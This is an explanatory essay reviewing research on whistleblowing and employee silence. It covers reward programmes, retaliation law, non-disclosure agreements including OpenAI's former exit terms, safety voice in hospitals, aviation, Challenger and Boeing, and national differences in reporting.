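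The SEC started a similar programme in 2011. It pays people whose information leads to a successful case 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and by October 2016 it had paid more than $100 million, according to Posner. Counting tips or payments doesn't show whether the programme reduces fraud. According to Chicago Booth, Lee estimated that state laws modelled on the False Claims Act cut a company's probability of accounting fraud by 7 percent, and that the SEC programme had a similar effect. If this is a relative reduction, and 10 percent of companies would otherwise commit fraud, the laws would lower that to 9.3 percent. As with any study of fraud, the estimate depends on how well the data capture unexposed fraud.

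Spagnolo and Nyreröd call the evidence on rewards "rather encouraging" in their survey of the research, *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*. But the accounting researcher Zheng argues in Collier's *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* that very large rewards may backfire. If managers know that any employee could become rich by reporting them, they may tell employees less, leaving fewer people with anything to report. The finding that whistleblowers kept reporting internally first doesn't settle this, because it concerns employees who already knew about the fraud.

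### Laws against retaliation

US employers can normally dismiss staff for any reason or none. Many states have made an exception that forbids firing workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation for an injury. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) found that injuries fell substantially after states adopted this exception. Better reporting can't easily explain the fall, because a law that makes workers less afraid to claim should, if anything, increase recorded injuries. The study didn't measure whistleblowing, though, and employers may have made workplaces safer because injured workers became more likely to claim rather than because anyone became more likely to go to a regulator.

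Dyck and colleagues found no such benefit from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection for employees of listed companies, but their records include only five frauds that employees exposed after it passed. Employees exposed 18 percent of frauds before the law; with so few cases afterward, their true share for the later period could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 percent. The law could have raised their share by half without the study detecting it. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, since one found an effect on injuries and the other could not have detected a moderate effect on reporting.

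Legal protection may also do little if employees rarely win. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, decided 2,263 complaints of retaliation under its main safety law in fiscal year 2021, according to Carrier Management (2022). It dismissed 54 percent of them and found merit in 21 complaints, less than 1 percent. Some of the others may have ended in a settlement that helped the employee. Even so, Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who has worked with thousands of whistleblowers, said he had never advised one to file such a complaint.

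In 2024 the Supreme Court made claims under Sarbanes-Oxley somewhat easier to win. It ruled that employees need to show only that their report contributed to the punishment, not that the employer intended to retaliate, as Hunton explains.

Telling employees about their protection can even discourage them from reporting misconduct. Hellegaard (2016) describes a study by the accounting researchers Wainberg and Perreault in which vivid assurances of protection from retaliation made people less likely to report. A long list of things the company promises not to do also reminds employees of what could go wrong. A company can hardly keep its protections secret, but it could avoid this effect by describing them briefly.

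### What workers say when secrecy agreements weaken

A non-disclosure agreement forbids sharing certain information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticizing the employer, even with facts that are already public. Companies often combine the two. Non-disclosure agreements cover about 57 percent of US workers, according to research cited in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022). These agreements protect trade secrets but can also hide misconduct.

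After the #MeToo movement drew attention to sexual harassment, three states barred employers from using secrecy agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work. California's law took effect in January 2019 and was the broadest. It covered all unlawful acts in the workplace and applied to agreements that workers had already signed. New Jersey's law, from March 2019, covered only discrimination, retaliation and harassment. Illinois's law, from January 2020, applied only to new agreements.

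Sockin and colleagues analysed over 3 million reviews that current and former employees posted on the website Glassdoor between 2015 and 2021. The three states also passed other measures against harassment at about the same time, so comparing them with the rest of the country was not enough. The researchers therefore also compared industries where secrecy agreements are common, such as finance (70 percent of workers), with industries where they are less common, such as construction (41 percent). A general improvement in how a state's employers behave should affect both kinds of industry. If ratings fell more in finance than in construction in these three states, but not in other states, the new limits on secrecy are the most likely cause.

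Ratings fell by about 0.16 stars out of five in an industry with average use of secrecy agreements. Workers wrote more about their employer's faults and about the same amount about its strengths. The share of reviews that mentioned harassment or bullying rose from about 1.9 to 2.3 percent. Workers who left poor ratings also became roughly a fifth less likely to hide their job title, which suggests they were less afraid of retaliation. In the version published in 2026, ratings fell by about 6 percent and mentions of harassment rose by 24 percent, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026).

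Complaints to the authorities are closer to whistleblowing than reviews are, but the evidence on them is less certain. Sexual harassment complaints to the federal agency that handles discrimination rose by 26 percent. For women, the increase was too small to distinguish from chance, partly because their complaints had already risen the year before. Workplace safety complaints rose by an estimated 43 percent, but that increase could also have been due to chance, and workers had new things to complain about during the pandemic.

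These results could in principle mean that workplaces became worse, not that workers became more candid. Sockin and colleagues think this unlikely, because managers have less reason to misbehave when staff can talk about it. In an early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) support this view with their finding that workplace safety improved after states limited these agreements. News coverage is another possible explanation, and it is harder to dismiss. Stories about non-disclosure agreements peaked just before the laws took effect, and controlling for this coverage reduced the estimated effect on ratings by 20 percent and on hidden job titles by 27 percent. Some workers may therefore have spoken up because of what they read rather than because of the laws.

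Even a large effect on reviews might not carry over to reporting fraud. Someone who warns job seekers about a bad boss, usually anonymously, risks much less than someone who sends documents to a prosecutor. But anonymity already protected reviewers before the laws changed, so weaker secrecy agreements might matter more to employees whose identity would be obvious.

The Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026) examined California's STAND Act, which limits secret settlements of assault and harassment claims, and found that the dramatic harms critics had predicted did not occur. Most of those it asked agreed that settlement amounts had not dropped, though critics of such laws often warn that employers will pay less to settle if they can't buy silence. People who had signed secret settlements described isolation, difficulty finding work and fear that the other side would enforce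 the agreement.

### SEC Rule 21F-17

Federal law also limits secrecy agreements. SEC Rule 21F-17, which took effect in 2011, forbids obstructing anyone from contacting the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. An agreement can break the rule even if the company never enforces it, because the wording may be enough to keep someone from contacting the SEC.

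The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. According to headlines from the law firm Ogletree, in 2023 the SEC fined a private employer whose exit agreements restricted whistleblower awards, and another firm paid $10 million over its non-disclosure agreements. Employees who are allowed to contact the SEC but must give up any award lose much of their incentive to report.

The rule doesn't protect an employee who talks to a journalist, posts on a forum or warns the public, and it covers only possible violations of securities law. An engineer who thinks a product is dangerous can rely on the rule if the company has misled investors about the danger, but not if the company has only been reckless.

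### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024, employees leaving OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had to sign a non-disparagement agreement, promising not to criticize the company, to keep their vested equity, The Information reports. Employees normally expect to keep vested equity because they have already earned it. The engineer in the earlier example would lose only unvested shares by leaving, but employees who left OpenAI without signing risked losing years of past pay. They also could not sell their shares on the stock market before refusing to sign, because OpenAI was a private company.

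Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and left. According to AIWI, an organization that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, he risked about $2 million in vested equity, 85 percent of his family's net worth. He first described his decision publicly on the forum LessWrong.

The terms became widely known in May 2024, and OpenAI withdrew them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate. According to a LessWrong post cited by AIWI, the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees for life, and only five had been publicly confirmed as released.

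In this case, a leading AI company made silence a condition for keeping large sums its staff had already earned. At least one person turned the money down, and the company dropped the terms after they became public. If Altman's account is right, the company never carried out its threat. The case doesn't show how much the agreements kept hidden. Some of the 500 may have had serious concerns, while others may have had nothing bad to say and signed readily. The refusal rate is also unknown, because others may have refused and never mentioned it.

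Sockin and colleagues could measure the effect of secrecy because they could compare the affected workers with workers in other states and industries. Researchers would need a similar comparison for OpenAI, such as how former employees' statements changed after the company withdrew the terms, compared with statements by former employees of an AI company that never had them. The studies of pay are even less applicable to OpenAI. Call and colleagues studied options whose value depends on the share price, whereas a former OpenAI employee could lose vested equity for a critical remark even if it had no effect on the company's value.

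## Speaking up about safety in hospitals, aviation and engineering

Nurses, pilots and engineers often keep safety concerns to themselves, or voice them and get no response, even when speaking up doesn't require a hotline, a lawyer or a reward. For example, a nurse who thinks a doctor has ordered ten times the right dose of a drug can usually speak to the doctor directly, and the doctor presumably doesn't want to harm the patient.

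Speaking up about safety is employee voice, but much of it is not whistleblowing, because nobody has committed any wrongdoing. A nurse who questions a doctor's prescription, for example, may have noticed a misplaced decimal point. The nurse is warning about harm that may never happen, whereas an accountant who reports a fraud is describing something that has already happened. The nurse also can't stay anonymous, may have only seconds to decide, and has to contradict a colleague in person.

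Suppose a nurse thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a doctor has ordered the wrong dose. Asking takes half a minute and an overdose could kill, so the nurse should ask. But nine times out of ten, the dose will be correct. A nurse who speaks up exactly as often as they should will therefore usually turn out to be mistaken, and colleagues who judge warnings by how often they prove right may stop listening.

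### Hospital units that record more errors

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) studied eight hospital units and found higher rates of detected drug errors where staff gave their nurse manager and their unit better ratings. She had expected units with better leadership and working relationships to have fewer errors.

Her explanation was that the detected error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. For example, a unit that makes 40 errors and reports a quarter of them will record 10, while a better unit that makes 20 and reports three-quarters will record 15. If a hospital punished the second unit for its higher number, its staff would learn to hide mistakes.

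The managers of these units behaved very differently from one another, according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*. One nurse in a punitive unit felt treated like a naughty two-year-old after making a mistake. Managers in the open units discussed their own mistakes with staff. Detected errors rose almost in a straight line with a unit's openness, the article reports. Eight units are too few to rule out other explanations, such as open units caring for sicker patients who need more drugs. But the study gives good reason not to treat a low error count as proof of safety.

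Edmondson thought these differences arose in small groups of roughly four to 20 people rather than in whole hospitals. A national average therefore combines wards where staff speak freely with wards where they don't. The largest such average comes from England's National Health Service (NHS), which invited over 1.5 million employees to take its latest annual survey in autumn 2025 and heard back from about 49 percent. NHS (2026) figures for its hospital, ambulance and other trusts show all four measures of raising concerns at their lowest in five years.

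| Staff who agree | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice | 75.2% | 71.6% | 71.1% |
| I am confident my organization would address that concern | 59.5% | 56.8% | 55.5% |
| I feel safe to speak up about anything that concerns me | 62.1% | 61.8% | 60.3% |
| I am confident my organization would address it | 49.8% | 49.5% | 47.6% |

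In every year shown, more staff felt safe speaking up than expected it to lead to any change. This fits the surveys of wrongdoing, in which people cite futility as a reason for silence at least as often as fear. Some of the staff who did not agree that they felt safe chose a neutral answer, so not all of them were afraid.

How safe staff say they feel may also be a poor guide to what they report. Among staff who had experienced harassment, bullying or abuse, the share who said that they or a colleague had reported it rose from 49 percent in 2021 to 55 percent in 2025. For physical violence, it rose from 71 to 75 percent. Patients and their relatives are responsible for much of this behaviour, so reporting it is easier than accusing a consultant of unsafe practice.

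In the same survey, 86 percent of staff said their organization encourages people to report errors and near misses, but only 59 percent said it treats the people involved fairly, according to an analysis by the charity Patient Safety Learning (2026). About 61 percent said they receive feedback about changes made as a result.

The NHS also has a network of Freedom to Speak Up guardians, whom staff can approach with concerns. A minister acknowledged that the survey's score for raising concerns had fallen, in the foreword to the ninth and final annual report of the National Guardian's Office, which supports the network. The score might have fallen further without the guardians, so the decline does not show that they failed.

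### Silence and listening in the cockpit

In *Silence That May Kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) asked 1,751 airline crew members about occasions when they could have spoken up. The crew members said they had kept quiet on half of those occasions, even though they have more reason than most people to speak up, because they are aboard the aircraft they are worried about.

Captains were silent least often. First officers, who fly beside the captain, and pursers, who lead the cabin crew, were silent most often. Flight attendants fell in between despite having the lowest rank, so silence did not simply increase as rank fell. First officers and pursers may find speaking up harder because they work directly with the captain and have to keep doing so afterwards. The main reasons crew members gave for silence were fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment, and operational pressures.

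Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, analysed transcripts of recordings from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018 and found that the flight crew had raised a hazard in all but two. They conclude that researchers cannot assume accidents happen because nobody spoke up.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Bienefeld and Grote asked about each occasion for speaking up, while Noort and colleagues counted an accident as a case of speaking up if anyone on the flight deck, including the captain, mentioned a danger at any point. Some of those remarks came far too late. On a United Airlines flight that ran out of fuel, for example, the first officer's remark that they couldn't reach any airport counts as speaking up. Nearly every crew will mention danger once the engines are failing. The figure of 170 out of 172 doesn't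 show how often someone spoke up while there was still time, which matters more.

Noort and colleagues also coded how others responded in the next three turns of conversation. Where others ignored or rejected concerns, the crew raised fewer of them, but this accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation between accidents. On one flight, a flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the captain was looking for a strobe light near the runway. The plane stalled and crashed. The captain seems to have been distracted rather than hostile, and a rule against retaliation would not have helped.

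### Crew training and confidential reports

Airlines began to introduce crew resource management, which trains qualified pilots in teamwork, in the early 1980s. A first officer practises getting the captain's attention, stating the problem, proposing an action and asking for agreement. Captains learn to invite such warnings and respond to them. Crews often rehearse this in a simulator, where a first officer can contradict the captain without endangering anyone.

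Noort and colleagues found that after about 1981, crews in the accident transcripts listened better but raised hazards less often. They suggest that a first officer whose captain listens the first time does not need to repeat the warning. Alternatively, the training may have prevented accidents in which crews would have spoken up, so those flights never entered the data.

Both explanations are plausible, but this is weak evidence that the training worked. Airlines adopted it at different times, aircraft and their warning systems also changed, and the study has no comparison group of untrained crews from the same years. The changes appeared only among airlines from countries where people are less accepting of hierarchy. For the improvement in listening, the published test statistic is much too small for the significance level printed beside it, so at least one of the two is probably a misprint.

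Confidential reporting lets crews describe problems they survived. In the United States, a pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude can report the mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The pilot keeps a receipt as proof of the report, and NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before they share the lesson.

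The protection is partial. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not normally fine the pilot or suspend their licence. To qualify, the pilot must have reported the mistake within ten days and have had no recent violations. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, so it gives pilots a reason to report honest mistakes but little reason to report rules they broke on purpose.

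In the cost-benefit inequality, this lowers both q, the chance of punishment, and R, the harm punishment does. Pilots also send the report to NASA, so they don't have to confess to an employer. It is harder to show that the system has reduced accidents, because the whole country adopted it at once, leaving no comparable group of US pilots without it, and flying became safer for many other reasons over the same decades. A rising number of reports also proves little, for the reason Edmondson found in hospitals.

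### The night before the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle, recommended against launching *Challenger* the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster, and the engineers feared that the cold would make the rubber too stiff to seal. They wanted to wait until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. After that launch they had found soot where hot gas had leaked past a seal.

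According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, NASA managers on the conference call challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break to discuss it among themselves. One of them told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

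Before a launch, engineers normally had to show that the shuttle was ready to fly. That night, as Thiokol witnesses told the commission, they felt they had to prove that it was not. This shift in the burden of proof matters because a danger can be well worth avoiding long before anyone can prove it. Delay makes sense when

p × L > D

where p is how much the delay would reduce the chance of disaster, L is the loss from a disaster and D is the cost of the delay. If losing the shuttle and its crew is 1,000 times as bad as waiting a day, it is worth waiting to avoid any added risk above 0.1 percent. An engineer who estimates the added risk at 1 percent has a very strong case for delay and no chance of proving that the launch will fail.

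Managers also had a legitimate need to tell strong warnings from weak ones. A shuttle has a huge number of parts, and if any engineer could stop a launch over a vague worry, it might never fly. Thiokol's presentation looked weak. Gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F, which made temperature seem less important.

The commission later compared all the earlier flights, including those without damage. The O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300. Nobody made this argument on the call, although the data existed. But the commission already knew what it was looking for, and it could choose where to divide warm flights from cold ones.

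In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. The original design allowed for no O-ring damage. When engineers first found some in 1981, they studied it, concluded that the joint could tolerate it and kept flying. Later flights came back with worse damage, and the engineers accepted that too. Each safe return made the previous decision to fly look sound. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance.

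On her account, Thiokol's engineers had helped to set the limits they now wanted to change, so their objection contradicted their own earlier analyses. It also did not meet NASA's usual standards for technical evidence, which required numbers rather than intuition. But not everyone had come to see the damage as normal. Six months before the launch, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned his managers in a memo that the seals could cause a catastrophe and cost lives.

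The safe flights were much weaker evidence than they seemed. If each of the 24 earlier launches had carried a 4 percent risk of disaster, the chance that all of them would succeed would have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38 percent. So 24 successful launches cannot show that the risk is small enough to accept with people on board.

### Boeing's reporting channels

The FAA authorizes more than 1,000 Boeing employees to inspect parts and approve designs on its behalf, although Boeing pays them. After two fatal 737 MAX crashes, the FAA surveyed Boeing engineers, and 35 percent raised concerns about conflicts of interest and a lack of independence, according to Levin, in *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*.

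Congress also ordered a review of how Boeing manages safety. An expert panel read over 4,000 pages of documents and seven surveys, and conducted more than 250 interviews. Its February 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

Boeing had a reporting programme called Speak Up, but employees did not trust it to keep them anonymous. Many were unsure which of the company's several reporting systems to use and preferred to tell their manager. The panel could not confirm that anyone systematically recorded and resolved those concerns. Employees who did file a formal report did not always learn the outcome.

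At Boeing, managers who decided on pay, promotion and discipline could also be assigned to investigate safety reports, including those from their own chain of command. The panel thought Boeing's reorganization of the employees who act for the FAA had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still punish these employees through their salaries or the order of furloughs.

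Boeing had a confidential, non-punitive reporting programme in Washington state under an agreement with the FAA and the machinists' union, but it did not cover every company site. The panel recommended extending it to all of them. It also noted that product safety had determined only about 4 percent of executives' annual bonuses for 2022. Boeing's safety slogan was "Seek, Speak & Listen", but the panel observed that seeking and listening got "little or no attention", according to The Air Current.

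The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) states that the agency accepted all 53 recommendations in September 2024, 44 of which were for Boeing alone. By then, Fortune (2024) reports, a union had made a new allegation of retaliation, involving two Boeing engineers who had acted for the FAA. The engineers had argued with supervisors over company practices for six months before Boeing re-evaluated the engineering work. The union said both then received identical negative performance reviews. Boeing said it had zero tolerance for retaliation.

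The FAA found that a Boeing employee had pressured a co-worker who was acting for the agency to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver it on time. The co-worker had already determined that the plane did not meet the standards. Boeing paid a $3.1 million fine in January 2026 for this and other violations, including some connected to a panel that blew off an Alaska Airlines plane in mid-air in January 2024, according to Reuters' *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026).

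In July 2026, after reviewing how Boeing builds and checks its planes for eight months, the FAA again let the company certify new 737 MAXs and 787s as airworthy (Walsh, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, 2026). In November 2026, the US transport department's inspector general began auditing how well the FAA oversees aircraft makers (Focal News, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*, 2026).

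The same month, Boeing's safety chief told a conference that difficult information usually surfaces first on the factory floor, and that managers who rely on dashboards and reports can lose touch with it. Reuters' *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information* (2026) adds that the company's commercial division had announced the day before that it would cut 5 percent of its workforce. Employees who fear for their jobs may be less willing to bring bad news. Neither the restored authority nor the speech shows whether Boeing's managers now respond better to concerns. Repeating the panel's interviews would provide better evidence.

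### Warnings that proved wrong

In these cases, somebody raised a concern inside the organization, and somebody with more authority discounted it. Something similar happened with the General Motors ignition switch. Investigators start with a disaster and look back for a warning, and they rarely examine warnings that managers rejected without any harm, so these cases don't show that managers habitually ignore good warnings. People who know an outcome also tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was, an error psychologists call hindsight bias.

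Suppose managers at a large engineering company receive 1,000 serious warnings over ten years, act on 700 and override 300. Three of the overridden warnings are followed by disasters. Each inquiry finds that managers overrode a warning, but 99 percent of the warnings they overrode were not followed by disasters.

The managers may still have been wrong to override the warnings. If acting on a warning would have prevented the disaster, overrides carried an average 1 percent risk of disaster. Overriding the warnings was a reasonable policy if a disaster is only 50 times as bad as a delay, but a bad one if it is 1,000 times as bad, even though it nearly always turned out well. An inquiry that studies only the three disasters can't estimate the risk of an override, so it can't determine which policy was better.

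The accident transcripts provide a partial check, because Noort and colleagues included accidents whether or not a dismissed warning had made them notorious. The crew responded well to every concern in 82 of the accidents and repeatedly ignored or rejected concerns in 33. Dismissed warnings are therefore common in aviation accidents but far from universal. Noort and colleagues had no transcripts from normal flights or close calls, which airlines guard carefully, so their data can't show how often a captain ignores a warning and lands safely.

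The NHS survey and Bienefeld and Grote's study covered staff whether or not anything had gone wrong, and both suggest that silence or doubt about being heard is part of ordinary work. The Boeing panel began its review ten months before the Alaska Airlines emergency, so hindsight about that event can't explain most of what it heard. But Congress had ordered the review after the two earlier crashes, and the panel did not inspect a company with a good safety record for comparison.

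These sources support the claim that organizations often handle concerns badly, but they don't show how often the concerns were right. To find out, researchers would have to record warnings as they arrive, note how managers respond, and track whether every warning proved right, including the ones people later forget.

### Remedies tested against a control group

The best controlled evidence comes from simulators, where researchers can stage the same mistake for every participant. A systematic review of attempts to improve speaking up describes two studies of anaesthetists, by Pian-Smith and colleagues and by Raemer and colleagues. Both studies used a workshop to teach techniques for speaking up, and simulated operations to give participants chances to challenge surgeons, other anaesthetists and nurses.

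*A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* reports that speaking up improved in Pian-Smith's study, but that Raemer's found no statistically significant change. Raemer's result deserves more weight because the study was a randomized trial, although a small trial can miss a modest benefit. Fear of a powerful senior doesn't easily explain why participants in both studies were less likely to speak up to the circulating nurse, who fetches supplies and assists the team.

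Changing how the senior person behaves looks more promising. Noort and colleagues cite simulations and laboratory experiments in which juniors spoke up more often, or sooner, when leaders encouraged them or used inclusive language. This fits Edmondson's observation that staff were more open about errors where managers discussed their own.

An actor playing a senior doctor may be easier to challenge than a real one, partly because the student won't have to work with the actor afterwards. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, the staff running the simulation noticed that the actors were dismissive rather than authoritative, and wondered whether this had made it easier for students to object.

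Another difficulty is that training can teach people to notice a problem as well as to speak up about it. *U Can't Touch This* (Schmutz, Grande and Sax, 2022) uses a simulation to separate the two. Anaesthesia teams worked with a doctor who deliberately broke minor hygiene rules. All the teams then received information about hygiene, and some also practised speaking up, before every team repeated the task. If the teams that practised improve more, better knowledge of the rules can't be the reason.

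Confidential reporting and the NHS guardians lack comparable evidence because they were introduced nationally rather than only in some places. Boeing could still provide such evidence if it extended its confidential programme to the remaining sites in random order, which would let researchers compare sites that had the programme with sites still waiting for it. Researchers would need to count defects found by independent inspectors as well as reports from staff, because staff may report more problems even if the number of problems hasn't risen.

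## Comparisons between countries

Most of the research on hotlines, rewards and secrecy agreements comes from the United States, and employees elsewhere may behave differently. Surveys find large gaps between countries in how often employees report wrongdoing. But measures of national culture explain surprisingly little about why individuals stay silent, though many people assume that workers in hierarchical or group-minded societies are more likely to keep quiet.

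### Four motives for silence in 33 countries

Knoll, Götz and colleagues (2021), in *International Differences in Employee Silence Motives*, surveyed 8,222 employees in 33 countries and 21 languages. Participants recalled times when colleagues or supervisors had acted in a wrong, inefficient, immoral or otherwise problematic way. They rated how often they had kept quiet for each of 12 reasons, from 1 (never) to 7 (very frequently). The reasons covered four motives for silence, including the resignation and fear that Pinder and Harlos had described.

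| Motive | Typical reason | Average score | Variation between countries | Highest sample | Lowest sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resigned | Nothing would change | 3.53 | 6% | Croatia, 4.60 | China, 2.57 |
| Fearful | Speaking up would hurt me | 3.21 | 5% | English-speaking Canada, 3.85 | China, 2.35 |
| Prosocial | Others would get into trouble | 3.60 | 5% | Croatia, 4.56 | Pakistan, 2.90 |
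| Opportunistic | I would lose an advantage or get extra work | 2.58 | 8% | English-speaking Canada, 3.43 | China, 1.84 |

At least 92 percent of the variation in each motive was between people in the same country. The Chinese and English-speaking Canadian samples were furthest apart on fear, but if the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random employee from the Chinese sample would still score higher than a random English-speaking Canadian about a quarter of the time.

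The scores measure how often people stay silent, so someone who rarely sees a problem will score low even if they never speak up. The samples were small, with a median of 225 people, and did not represent whole countries. For example, 75 percent of the Japanese participants were managers, compared with 11 percent of the Chinese participants. But adjusting for age, gender and managerial rank hardly changed the share of variation in scores that was between countries.

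### Power distance and collectivism

To test whether culture explained the differences between countries, Knoll and colleagues used national scores for power distance and collectivism from GLOBE, an international research programme on culture and leadership. Power distance is how far people in a society expect power to be concentrated at the top. Collectivism is, broadly, an emphasis on the group over the individual, and GLOBE measures two kinds. In-group collectivism is pride, loyalty and cohesion in families and organizations. Institutional collectivism is how far a society's institutions encourage and reward sharing resources and acting together.

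The researchers expected power distance and in-group collectivism to correlate positively with resigned and prosocial silence. Power distance did, with correlations of about 0.4 for both. It had no clear link to silence motivated by fear, although a moderate one remains possible because GLOBE scores were available for only 22 samples. In-group collectivism had no clear link to any motive. Countries with more institutional collectivism had less resigned silence (a correlation of −0.48), perhaps because people there see raising a problem as helping the group.

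The researchers tested whether each of nine cultural dimensions was related to each of four motives. Four of the 36 results were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two. The result for institutional collectivism would remain significant after a correction for the number of tests, but those for power distance would not.

Power distance, in-group collectivism and assertiveness together explained 20 percent of the variation between countries in resigned silence. Variation between countries was only 6 percent of the total variation among individuals, so the three dimensions explained roughly 1 percent of that total (0.20 × 0.06).

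### Students in South Korea, Turkey and the UK

Culture may affect how people prefer to report wrongdoing as well as whether they report it. In *Cultural orientation and attitudes towards different forms of whistleblowing*, Park, Blenkinsopp and colleagues (2008) asked 759 students in South Korea, Turkey and the UK about a man who discovers that his company's sales department has manipulated its books to evade tax. The students rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would approve of various ways of reporting it. The table shows how much higher they rated the first option in each pair.

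| Preference | South Korea | Turkey | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal over external | 0.96 | 0.84 | 1.59 |
| Anonymous over named | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Formal over informal | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.60 |

All three groups clearly preferred internal reports. South Korean students cared much more about anonymity than the others, and British students cared more about official channels. The two smallest preferences in Turkey could easily be due to chance.

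The researchers also measured each student's own individualism and collectivism, and whether they saw themselves as equal to others or as part of a hierarchy. These attitudes predicted students' views on ways of reporting less well than nationality did, and the same attitude sometimes had opposite effects in different countries. Self-reliant students who saw themselves as equal to others were less likely to approve of named reporting in the UK but more likely to approve of it in Turkey. Only 21 of 72 possible links between attitudes and ways of reporting were statistically significant, and most of those were weak.

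This is decent evidence against assuming that someone described as collectivist will object to whistleblowing. It is weaker evidence that personal values don't matter, because the researchers had to drop 14 of their 24 questions about values and measured some of the attitudes with only two questions. Such short scales contain a lot of random error, which makes real links look smaller. The students were also judging someone else's behaviour, and few would have had a career to lose.

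### National gaps in reporting and retaliation

Surveys of employees who saw actual misconduct show much larger differences. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *2023 Global Business Ethics Survey Report* (2023), reporting rates within a single region ranged from 49 percent in Japan to 90 percent in India. The rates in the United States (62 percent) and China (63 percent) were almost identical.

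Japan also had the lowest reporting rate in the Institute of Business Ethics' *Ethics at Work 2024*, at 41 percent, followed by Hong Kong at 47 and Germany at 53, according to the institute's report on Germany. The average was 64 percent. About 750 people took part in a typical country, but the rates cover only those who had seen misconduct, roughly a fifth to a quarter of them, so each national rate has a margin of error of about 8 points. The difference between Hong Kong and Germany could therefore be due to chance, but two separate surveys found that reporting is unusually rare in Japan.

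One would not have predicted this from the silence scores, because Japanese employees scored slightly below average on fear and further below average on resignation. One likely reason is that they notice less misconduct. In the ECI survey, only 40 percent said they had seen any, compared with 85 percent in Kenya.

Retaliation also varies widely. In the ECI survey, 74 percent of Indian employees who reported misconduct said they suffered for it, compared with 30 percent in Brazil. India therefore combines very high reporting with very high retaliation, which is hard to explain if fear of retaliation mostly determines national reporting rates. In the IBE survey, 41 percent of Irish employees who spoke up reported retaliation, according to IFSC News, compared with 29 percent in neighbouring Britain, according to Portfolio Adviser's *Employees ‘fear retaliation’ as workplace bullying and sexual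 harassment goes unreported*.

Some national reporting rates change too quickly for culture to be the main cause. Between 2020 and 2022, the rate fell from 76 to 63 percent in China and from 71 to 62 percent in the United States. Part of each drop may come from how the survey was run, because ECI has used different outside companies to collect its data.

### Hotline records by region

NAVEX's *2026 Regional Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) divides its hotline data by region. At the median organization based in North America, 52 percent of reports were anonymous, compared with about 60 percent at those in Europe or Asia-Pacific. The median delay between incident and report was 7 days in North America, 13 in Europe and 14 in Asia-Pacific.

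The pattern for anonymity reverses when NAVEX sorts reports by where they came from. Reports from Europe were the least likely to be anonymous, at 50 percent, compared with 55 percent for reports from North America. European employees of American companies count as North American in the first comparison but as European in this one, so the employer, and not just the employee's background, seems to affect whether people report anonymously.

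Record-keeping probably affects regional anonymity rates too. North American organizations logged 42 percent of their reports through channels other than the phone line and web form, compared with 29 percent in Asia-Pacific. Most of these other reports were made in face-to-face conversations, where the employee can hardly be anonymous. A company that records more conversations will therefore have a lower anonymity rate even if its employees are no braver. The regions are also very broad, with "Asia-Pacific" including Australia and the Middle East, and more than 80 percent of the reports come from North America.

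The delays are harder to explain this way, because they are similar whether NAVEX groups reports by headquarters location or by where the reports came from. NAVEX suggests that North American employees may have more trust that their organization will act, but the data do not measure trust.

### Explanations other than culture

Laws and job markets affect what an employee risks by reporting. Park and colleagues cite research on Japanese executives, who tend to spend their whole career at one company and so have a lot to lose if they are fired. An American engineer with the same values but several outside job offers would risk much less. Higher unemployment benefits led to more safety complaints in the United States, so differences in benefits between countries could plausibly affect reporting too.

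Employees may also have good reason to distrust their employer and to expect that reporting will lead to nothing. The Institute of Business Ethics found that, of employees in the 16 countries it studied, those in Japan were the least likely to know of a confidential way to report misconduct and had the poorest opinion of their manager's commitment to ethics. NAVEX found that nearly a quarter of the reports that investigators upheld in Asia-Pacific organizations led to no action.

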